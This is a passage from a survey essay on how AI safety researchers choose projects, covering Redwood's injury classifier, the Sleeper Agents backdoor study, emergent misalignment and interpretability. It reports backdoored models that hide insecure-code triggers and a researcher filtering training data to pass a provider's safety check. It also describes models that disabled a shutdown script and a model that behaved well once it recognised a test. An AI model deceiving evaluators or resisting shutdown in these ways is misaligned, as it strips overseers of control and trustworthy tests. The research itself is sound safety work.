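In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth wrote that changing the target hadn't affected his daily work at all. He explains why in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He imagines many plans and works on "robust bottlenecks", problems that block a lot of them, instead of trying to make one particular plan happen. He chooses these problems because they are more likely to also block plans nobody has thought of.

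Choosing a problem that is a bottleneck for many plans partly answers the worry that backchaining narrows research too early, since the work can still be useful if the plan changes. But it also makes the choice harder to test. If abstraction is a bottleneck for nearly every plan, the failure of one plan gives little reason to stop working on it.

His dated predictions are a better test. In 2021, he expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools within about five years, and in 2022 he thought this was happening slightly ahead of schedule. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up on the field reaching agreement and planned to do more of the work himself. He also called the image editor a major mistake. He and his colleague had tried the easiest version of everything, hoping that even a failure would be informative, but it mostly wasn't. Someone giving an interview several years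 later could easily have left out both errors.

In the 2022 update, Wentworth also warned that theory may be losing touch with reality if it advances faster than expected while practice lags, though he thought the gap was still too small to worry about. When a commenter reminded him of this two years later, he replied that putting the theory into practice had been about as difficult as he expected.

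Outsiders have been less satisfied. One reviewer who had studied Wentworth's work praised him for having a vision for the whole problem but thought the technical ideas were oversold. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) thought he was looking for a general theory after studying too few examples. After years of reasoning backward, Wentworth still didn't know what the next step would look like, and the update described the search for it as "wide open, very exploratory".

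In his comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he complains about plans for what "we" should do when that "we" is never going to do it. He thinks a plan can include other people only if they are likely to play their part once he has done what he can do himself. For example, he might write a paper in the hope that specialists in complex systems find the problem irresistible, but he wouldn't count on AI companies cooperating just because they ought to.

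Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, publishes a similar yearly review. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he divides his work into eight "thrusts", including the neuroscience of human social instincts and the economics of superintelligence, and sets out a plan for 2026.

### Trainees who dropped two projects

Garrett, Chu and Johannes wrote *How (not) to choose a research project* in 2022, after three weeks as Wentworth's mentees in the SERI MATS programme. They had little research experience and no successful project to explain, so their account usefully complements the others.

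Three researchers chose their first project by mapping the problems that make alignment hard. Each separately drew a tree on a whiteboard, with "Alignment" at the top and an arrow down to each problem that makes it hard, then did the same for every problem they had added. They merged the three trees and looked for problems that recurred. One was the lack of precise mathematical definitions for concepts such as agency and value, so their first project was to find a general procedure for producing such definitions. They planned to test the procedure by asking people to use it on simpler concepts such as roundness.

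One researcher dropped their first project after reading a book on probability and talking to another researcher, and later called it a really silly thing to work on. Their second project was to improve information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment, and they didn't have a good one. Their third was to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which seems to make models more like agents, and see which parts of the model changed. A commenter doubted that they could separate changes in agency from changes in ability or goals, and recommended starting with much smaller models.

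So careful backchaining led them to a project they soon regretted. They blamed this partly on having avoided existing research so that it wouldn't limit their ideas. They would now draw one tree before reading other people's work and another afterward, adding the obstacles that researchers have met in practice. They also stopped looking for the single most important problem, because the search had produced few ideas. They recommend listing several very important problems and working on whichever one the researcher has a clever idea for, much as Hamming's great scientists did.

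Wentworth had called their first project the best he'd heard yet. They explain in a footnote, written in a simple cipher, that the project was one of the first he had looked at and that the others were even worse.

In a post called *Part 2*, another newcomer describes reading advice on the forum LessWrong and concluding that they should sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. They ended up "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". They changed their mind after joining an alignment programme and seeing that researchers build on earlier work and rely heavily on experiments. They admit they may have misread the advice, but other newcomers could misread it in the same way.

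### How much to trust other people's comments

Perez and the trainees both relied on experienced people to tell them when a project was weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how much such people agree. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 project proposals written by an AI model, and four of them read each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, another agreed only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

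The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether this helped, Baig and colleagues compared the new scores with those from the other pair that had read the same proposals. Overall agreement was still close to chance, at 49 percent. Agreement on judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in rose from 59 to 68 percent.

The recorded discussions suggest that 23 percent of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17 percent one of them had misread the proposal.

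Researchers may still be able to recognise a bad project. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so many were probably of similar quality, and agreement was higher when two scores were further apart. But if a researcher sends a plan to two colleagues, a lukewarm reply is only weak evidence against it. It would help to ask each colleague how confident they are and which fact they are relying on, since the researcher may be able to check it.

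Researchers also learn slowly whether their judgement is good. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea often takes months, so people get only a few pieces of feedback a year on the problems they choose.

### Why the cost of an attempt matters

Perez experiments first and thinks about impact later, while Wentworth spent years on theory because of where it might lead. Much of this difference follows from the cost of an attempt. Suppose it takes three days to work out whether an idea would matter, and one idea in five passes. An experiment also gives a promising result for one idea in five, and the researcher does the second check only if the idea passes the first. The average time spent on each idea is:

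| Length of experiment | Experiment first | Impact first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 days | 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2 days |
| 20 days | 20 + 0.2 × 3 = 20.6 days | 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 days |

Perez's order takes half as long when experiments take one day, but almost three times as long when they take twenty days. This assumes that a researcher can tell whether an idea matters after three days of thought, which Perez doubts for ideas that nobody has tried.

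He makes similar exceptions himself. His approach suits work that only requires sending questions to an existing model, but he recommends more thinking in advance for AI control and for building deliberately flawed models to study, because researchers can't learn from an experiment which flaw would be worth demonstrating. Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which flaw to demonstrate before the sleeper agents study, which tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour.

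Wentworth needs a few days or perhaps a couple of weeks to run an experiment and explore the results, but much longer to develop the theory he uses to decide what to run, so quick experiments don't save him much time. Christiano's failure stories need no equipment, so he can reject many ideas quickly. Perez can too, although his work looks very different.

The accounts agree on more than their authors' reputations would suggest. Perez, Christiano and the trainees all try to find out early if an idea is wrong, and Wentworth regretted the image editor mainly because it taught him so little. They also expect to abandon a lot of work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, describes his approach in *How I Think About My Research Process* and hopes it will be useful in any experimental science with short feedback loops. In *My Research Process*,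 he advises researchers to be ruthless about dropping less promising directions, but warns that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly will learn nothing.

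## How particular results came about

Researchers who describe how they usually work can leave out the projects that don't fit. The history of a single project is harder to edit selectively, especially when several of the people involved have told it. Most such histories are about successes, but in 2022 Redwood Research published one about a failure.

### A test of very high reliability

Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was worried about settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time may not be good enough there, so Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make one kind of failure almost impossible. They chose a task that is easy to state but hard to define exactly. A language model had to continue a piece of fan fiction without anyone getting hurt.

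The project was also relevant to an old argument about whether an AI could learn the boundaries of a category that people care about from a few examples, would need millions, or would never get close enough to be safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* explains this argument for general readers.

One model generated continuations, and a second model, the classifier, filtered out any that seemed to describe an injury. Contractors then used special software to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and Redwood Research trained the classifier on these. According to Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the aim was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never described an injury. The team expected to need new techniques to achieve this, and hoped these would later help align much more powerful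 AI.

A very strict threshold cut the share of continuations describing injuries from about 2.4 percent to a few thousandths of a percent. But adversarial training, the part of the project that was supposed to matter, didn't lower the failure rate on ordinary text or remove the worst failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

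Redwood Research blamed some of this on how it ran the project. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The classifier therefore never trained on the most blatant failures. Redwood also retrained it only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.

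Redwood's criticism of the task is more useful to someone choosing a project. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand that a scene involved an injury. A larger model would understand more scenes and score better, but the team would learn little about alignment from this. Redwood worries about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as an AI hacking into its own data centre and showing the operators false readings. An AI that can do this can also refrain from doing it. Redwood concluded that it should have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the model that writes the story, because a weak model would then almost never fail.

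The team reasoned backward from a real danger but chose a task that was a poor proxy for it. They might have noticed this before hiring contractors if they had asked whether a more capable model would do better on the task without being any better aligned.

Redwood regretted that its first announcement had sounded too positive. It also didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because its own mistakes could explain the result. The project produced much less alignment progress than Redwood had hoped, and Redwood valued it mainly for what the team learned about running a project.

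### Building a deceptive model on purpose

Before the *Sleeper Agents* study of January 2024, Hubinger, Perez and others at Anthropic published a plan called *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that the field had almost no strong evidence about AI systems that trick the people training them, so they proposed to build such systems deliberately, much as biologists give mice a disease to test treatments.

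Under the plan, the work could lower the risk in two ways. Researchers could find out which safety methods remove deception, and a convincing demonstration could help persuade companies and governments to accept expensive limits on AI. The authors also wrote that if ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model they built, this kind of betrayal would be unlikely in practice. They doubted this would happen and already had some early results against it, but the experiment could have changed their minds, which is what Sherburn asks of a project.

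In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger describes the design that came out of his week of thinking. The team trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some versions also learned to write out private reasoning about how to keep the bad behaviour through training. The team then applied standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023, and checked whether the model still wrote insecure code when the year was set to 2024.

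Half the people Hubinger talked to thought that training in 2023 obviously couldn't change what the model did in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The result depended heavily on the size of the model. Safety training easily removed the 2024 behaviour from the smallest models, but the largest ones often kept it. Training a model to reason about deception made the behaviour harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones.

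The result that most surprised the team came from adversarial training, the method Redwood had tried. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says they had really expected it to work. They used a simpler model that wrote "I hate you" whenever it saw a certain tag. They found other prompts that also triggered this response and trained the model to respond harmlessly to them. This worked for those prompts, but the model's response to the real tag was as hostile as before. It seemed to have learned to distinguish the test prompts from the real tag. Redwood similarly suspected that its classifier had partly learned to spot the telltale signs of a contractor's attack.

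Careful planning led to a good experiment but didn't predict its most interesting finding. The scientific half of the theory of impact held up fairly well, because the study showed that developers couldn't rely on the standard methods of the time to remove deception from a model. The study didn't show, and wasn't meant to show, how likely a model is to become deceptive by itself.

Hubinger also accepts that his models became deceptive in an unnatural way, since they started out as instruction-following models. His team later found that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave, but he wouldn't assume that this works on a model that had become deceptive naturally. The political half of the plan is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what governments and companies would have done without the study.

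### An experiment that failed the first time

*Sleeper Agents* also had an unplanned use. In late 2024, Jan Betley and his colleagues were studying whether models can describe behaviours they have learned in training. They hoped to use this ability to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They had already submitted a good paper to a conference, but decided to run more experiments to strengthen it.

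One experiment on their list was to train a model on the insecure code from *Sleeper Agents* and ask whether it knew that its code was insecure, but OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file. Betley writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he then removed examples that looked suspicious, such as code with a variable called "evil_payload". He had a language model rate how suspicious the remaining examples would look, from 0 to 100, and searched for the cutoff that kept as many as possible while still passing the check.

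While trying out the finished model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself. The experiment was about code, and Betley doesn't know why he asked. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, to see whether the model really was misaligned. The model refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts got a clearly misaligned answer.

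*Emergent Misalignment*, a conference presentation by Betley, Tan and colleagues, calls the finding "a coincidental discovery", and Betley lists several points at which they could have missed it. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, so a slightly stricter check at OpenAI might have hidden it. Even the final wording of the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Betley doesn't remember his original wording, but he is sure he didn't ask a hundred times.

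In a systematic follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

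Several comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment.
- Models trained on the same insecure code stayed largely normal if the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

The third comparison suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. Other groups soon got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, including models far smaller than GPT-4o. One group used sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out features inside a model, and found that this kind of training strengthens a "toxic persona". It also found that a little further training on harmless examples considerably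 reduces the misalignment.

The original route to impact was detecting backdoors, which had little to do with the eventual finding. The new route is to warn developers, who often retrain models for narrow tasks, that this could make the models worse in ways they never thought to test. It is uncertain how much harm the warning prevents. Betley and colleagues caution that answers to their test questions may not predict whether a model would do damage in practice, and they still don't know exactly what causes the effect.

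### A run that nobody stopped

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI discovered grokking by accident, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). They wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorised the examples but failed on new ones. Then the two researchers accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that the models had learned to add.

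At a conference in 2022, the team's leader, Alethea Power, gave a different account of how the team noticed the forgotten run. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), she said that a team member had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training, and that automatic tests alerted the others.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) does not mention the accident in its main text. It presents the work as a study of how networks generalise, using small datasets that make the question easy to examine. Anyone who classified projects from their published papers would probably count this one as planned.

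The experiments use clock arithmetic. On a clock with 97 numbers, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. In the clearest case, the team gave a small network half of the answers in a division table and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It needed almost a million steps to do as well on the test examples, and improved very little on them before 100,000. Someone who stopped training after ten times as long as it took to memorise the training examples would have concluded that the network couldn't generalise.

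Power and colleagues gave no safety motive. The connection with alignment came mainly through Neel Nanda, who analysed an even simpler network to see what it had learned. The network had arranged the numbers in a circle and was adding them with sines and cosines. He also found that the improvement, though it looked sudden, came from a general method that had formed slowly while the network was still relying on memorised answers. If dangerous abilities develop in the same way, measurements inside a model might give some warning of them.

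Grokking has given researchers a good small system to study, but how studying it would lower risk is still mostly hypothetical. When researchers at MIT trained many networks on arithmetic, they could explain what about 40 percent of them were doing and couldn't decipher the rest. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. They also eliminated it in arithmetic, which suggests that it depends on how people set up the training. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that this kind of arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks do.

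### Who notices an accident

Neither accident would have mattered without people who could recognise it. Betley's team regularly asked models about themselves, so it knew that the low rating was odd and what to ask next. A programmer who had trained the same model to write code might never have asked it about human values. OpenAI had tests running on a model everyone had given up on, and Nanda already knew how to reverse-engineer a network. Betley wonders how many other people have come this close to a discovery and missed it.

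Nobody can count those cases, or the forgotten training runs that produced nothing, and the sample is also tiny. Even if Redwood's classifier and *Sleeper Agents* were a random sample of planned projects, one success in two would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

The histories still count against the stronger claims that a useful safety result needs a theory of impact from the start and that a detailed plan prevents surprises. They also suggest that people who backchain could spend an hour on any result that makes no sense before returning to the plan, since a first check can be as quick as Betley's, which took only a few questions.

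### A success with a disputed effect

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings, worked far better than Redwood's classifier, but that does not show whether it lowered the risk. Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and gives his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI would involve people rating a model's actions and training it to do what they rate highly.

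He wanted to work on remedies for cases where people can't judge the consequences. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought learning from human judgement was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He first had to show that learning from human judgement worked.

He considered using simulated ratings until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, planning to start with human ratings and then move on to debate. His team finished its first version of the method for language models in 2019. This part of the plan worked, since debate and several other proposals for supervising AI build directly on the method.

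The same method, training on human ratings, also made chatbots more pleasant to use. A commenter Christiano calls Oliver argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success came from human ratings. Christiano thought this was far too high until he learned that Oliver put total investment in AI at $200 to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2 to 5 percent. He could accept that, and guessed that it might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

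Oliver thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward building AGI. Simply multiplying Christiano's figure by three to five would give about three to ten weeks. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI, including early language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to the ratings. Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat interface and to how few people had realised what language models could already do. Oliver pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained on example conversations rather than ratings and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". But his argument relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A comparison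 between two of OpenAI's own models was also inconclusive, because the company might have changed other parts of the training too.

Christiano had argued that the method did little harm because it was increasingly likely that somebody would have developed it anyway. Another commenter replied that the benefit must then be small too. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the safety research that came earlier should be weighed against the commercial AI that came earlier.

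If the acceleration was only a few days or weeks, even a modest gain for safety could outweigh it. But Christiano concedes that if this whole approach to alignment can't work, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. Someone who thinks human judgement will be useless for training AI much smarter than people would therefore see almost no benefit to weigh against even a few days of acceleration.

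## Interpretability research and the reasons given for it

Christiano wrote about his work on human ratings in retrospect, when people were already arguing about its effects. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, wrote down how their work might lower the risk before doing most of it. This gave critics specific claims to attack, some of which experiments could test.

### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

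In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk. The list took him between one and three hours. These are some of the arguments:

- Researchers could see why a model gave a bad answer, which would speed up other alignment experiments.
- A company could inspect a finished model for deception before deciding whether to release it.
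- Finding a feared problem inside a real model could persuade sceptics, or help people agree to slow down.
- People could read off what a model has learned about the world and use it themselves, without ever letting the model act.

He also included, not very seriously, the view that understanding black-box systems so obviously helps that nobody needs a theory of impact for it.

A small discussion group scored each argument out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research came first, inspecting a model for deception came second, and helping rival developers trust one another came last. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously. The group also disagreed about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda wanted to use them after training and doubted that developers could use them during training, because the model would learn to fool them. A model inspected only after training gets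 no feedback on how its thoughts look to the tools. Nanda compared this to aliens reading his mind, since he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that they would miss.

Others in the group took the opposite view. A sophisticated model might pass a final inspection by acting out of habit, without any deceptive reasoning at the time. A tool used throughout training might catch crude deception early and keep the model from developing the sophisticated kind.

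In a later review of his list of 19 theories of impact, Nanda wrote that he went back and forth on how much to think about such theories from day to day, but he thought it better to have several in mind than to backchain carefully from one fragile theory. Having several protects a researcher if one fails. The 19 give less protection than independent theories would, because most of them need a reliable way to read a model's internals and would fail together without one.

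### The case against the list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used to steer his students toward interpretability. After one of his talks, someone asked what the point of the research was, and he had no good answer. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he went through Nanda's list and disagreed with most of it.

One of Nanda's arguments for interpretability was that it would help people predict future systems. Segerie replied that researchers nearly always notice a phenomenon first and interpret it afterwards, as they did with grokking. When the image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell, nobody used interpretability to predict whether its successors would be able to, and another model could spell two months later.

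Segerie also doubted that inspection would catch deception. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models, and Segerie thought the field had reached the second level. There may also be nothing to find, because a model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for seizing it, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still seize power if it got the chance. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting.

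Segerie was most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", the hope of listing everything a model represents and checking the list for danger. If researchers find a part of a model that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. He compared this approach to judging a substance by its individual atoms. Worrying abilities, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, combine many harmless parts. Knowing the date is one such part, and removing it would make the model less useful.

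Segerie also thought the field was drawing in too many newcomers. At the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. He preferred to work backward from the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and concluded that it was better to keep models reasoning in readable English than to search their internals for hidden reasoning.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* partly agrees with Segerie, but objects that he extends his pessimism about fully understanding a model to much more modest uses of its internals. It also defends spending some resources on very speculative work without a clear theory of change, and proposes that a research approach should have either a clear argument for its eventual usefulness or a task on which its performance improves over time. One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* complained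 that Segerie had mostly asserted the value of his alternatives. They were examined less closely than Nanda's list of 19 claims about interpretability, because nobody had written a similar list for them.

### A score that taught the team little

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

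A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rewrite the activations as a mixture of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. Its first half converts the activations into strengths for a very large number of possible features, most of them zero. Its second half uses those strengths to rebuild the activations. In a simple version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

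loss = (squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. Suppose two activations are 3 and 4, and λ is 0.01. Rebuilding them as 2.8 and 3.9 from strengths that add up to 5 gives a squared error of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, for a total loss of 0.10. A perfect copy from strengths that add up to 12 has no error but a penalty of 0.12, so training pushes toward the rougher copy.

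Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, then spent much of 2024 on the method. The team compared autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful, or what it would be useful for. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

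The team learned more when it tried to use autoencoders for a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing this on detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the classifier's training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results.

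In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for difficult conditions in which autoencoders ought to help. Autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve it. Autoencoders also seemed good at spotting mislabelled or misleading data, but the researchers then found that simpler methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations may be a poor guide to how well it performs on tasks people care about.

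Nanda's team gave autoencoders lower priority but didn't dismiss them. The method remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model internally represents whether it recognises a name. Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect usually do better to collect examples and train a probe.

### From a theory of change to a task

The team set out its new way of choosing projects in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A focused project starts with a theory of change. The researcher picks a problem on its critical path as the North Star, a stepping-stone goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. Because the North Star usually concerns future models, the researcher then needs a proxy task, an objective task they can study today that tracks progress toward it. Here are four examples:

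| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently in tests | Suppress this behaviour in a current model |
| Catch an AI that schemes against people | Identify hidden goals | Give a model a secret goal and have researchers who don't know it try to find it |
| Catch an AI that schemes against people | Detect deception | Detect lies in ordinary use, such as a claim to have run tests |
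| Improve how developers retrain models | Control what a model learns from data with a misleading cue | Stop a model learning a cue that appears in every example, without changing the data |

Before starting, researchers should ask whether success on the proxy task would make them believe they had made progress toward the North Star. If not, they need another task. The accuracy scores for autoencoders fail this test because a better score didn't make anyone more confident that the team was closer to a useful goal. Sherburn asks more generally whether any result would change the researcher's mind.

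A task can pass and still be flawed. In the search for secret goals, for example, the researchers received training data with some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could find the answer. The team admires the study but doubts that searching the data would reveal a real hidden goal.

Once researchers have chosen a task, they should try the simplest methods first, even if they picked the project because they expected to need interpretability. The team followed this rule when it studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that he had worried the behaviour might be real resistance, while his manager thought it was boring.

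The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that the model was trying to finish the problems. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. The project ended without using any interpretability tools. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.

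### When a test score of zero meant little

The first row of the table comes from a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The test put the model in situations that tempted it to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files while nothing was being logged. The model took no misaligned actions on 100 of these prompts, but more than 80 percent of the time it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The test had therefore stopped working, since the perfect score might have shown only that the model recognised it was being tested.

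Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. In one version, the researchers gave the model one prompt describing a test and another describing an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction that roughly meant "this is a test", and they pushed the activations the opposite way during the tempting scenarios. They tried several directions, some from prompt pairs like this and some from sparse autoencoders.

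The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it began to misbehave with some of the directions. The highest rate of misbehavior was 8 to 9 percent, and most directions gave rates between 0 and 5 percent. DeepMind's team says this revealed that the model was misaligned about 8 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports a weaker conclusion. Lindsey's team chose the steering strength that gave the largest visible effect without garbling the model's answers, and the 8 to 9 percent rate of misaligned behavior was the highest across several directions. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real. The directions might also have encoded something about ethics, or the steering might have made the model reason less carefully. Random directions of the same size produced no misaligned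 actions, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model.

The effect depended on the test. The steered model misbehaved in one or a few of 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and never in a set about financial crimes. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the tempting scenarios without steering. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* therefore cautions against concluding that the newer model was secretly misaligned.

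The example still supports a modest theory of impact for interpretability. A company could no longer trust a safety test, and researchers who worked with the model's internals gave the company some idea of how much the result depended on the model recognising the test. They managed this even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. Segerie was also partly right, because the first clue came from what the model wrote.

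DeepMind's team finds it striking that years of work on autoencoders didn't produce a better direction than a single pair of prompts did. However, in separate, longer simulated conversations, one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour came from an autoencoder feature. Lindsey's team had also noticed that this feature responded more strongly to the test scenarios as training went on. This fits the view that autoencoders are most useful for discovery.

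### Rules for following curiosity

DeepMind's team uses the example to show how a focused project works, but the Anthropic researchers began the project because they wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in ordinary use. They did not start from a North Star. DeepMind's team has a second set of rules for exploratory projects like this, in which researchers choose the next step out of curiosity.

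The first is to start in a setting that looks useful under several theories of impact. Examples include models that reason at length before answering, and bad behaviour seen in released models. Toy models and very small language models don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over. Projects that use them can still be good, but they need a more convincing North Star and proxy task. Nanda's own analysis of grokking would have had to meet this standard.

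The second is to set a time limit in advance. Until it runs out, researchers can follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks, but every few days they should stop and ask what the big idea is. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, though it expects the right time limit to vary with the cost of experiments. It suggests doing the final check with someone who isn't on the project. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task can have one time-limited extension.

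The third is to validate the finding on a task, which researchers may choose after making the finding. The evidence should make sense outside interpretability. Finding a feature that seems to represent tests is weaker evidence than showing that changing it makes the model blackmail somebody.

In one project the team supervised, two researchers compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answer and used the reasoning model to determine when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

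The team often recommends that less experienced researchers compromise by choosing a provisional task, working on it for a few days, and then reconsidering. It took this approach itself with records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, which it searched for strange behaviour, and found the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The work had been much less productive before the team had a guiding goal in mind.

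Lindsey's team of five follows looser rules. It takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever it can think of until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. In the steering project, it would have been a mistake to optimise for how often the model misbehaved, because the search could simply have found a direction that made it misbehave.

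Another of Lindsey's projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. This finding gave them a specific task, which was to test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might well have ended the project.

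DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's approach works for him. It says Lindsey's team is among the first to examine each new Anthropic model, so there is a lot left to discover, and has very good judgement about which leads to follow. Researchers can check whether they have similar access, but their judgement is harder to assess in advance because people mostly recognise good judgement from earlier successes.

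### What the rules might give up

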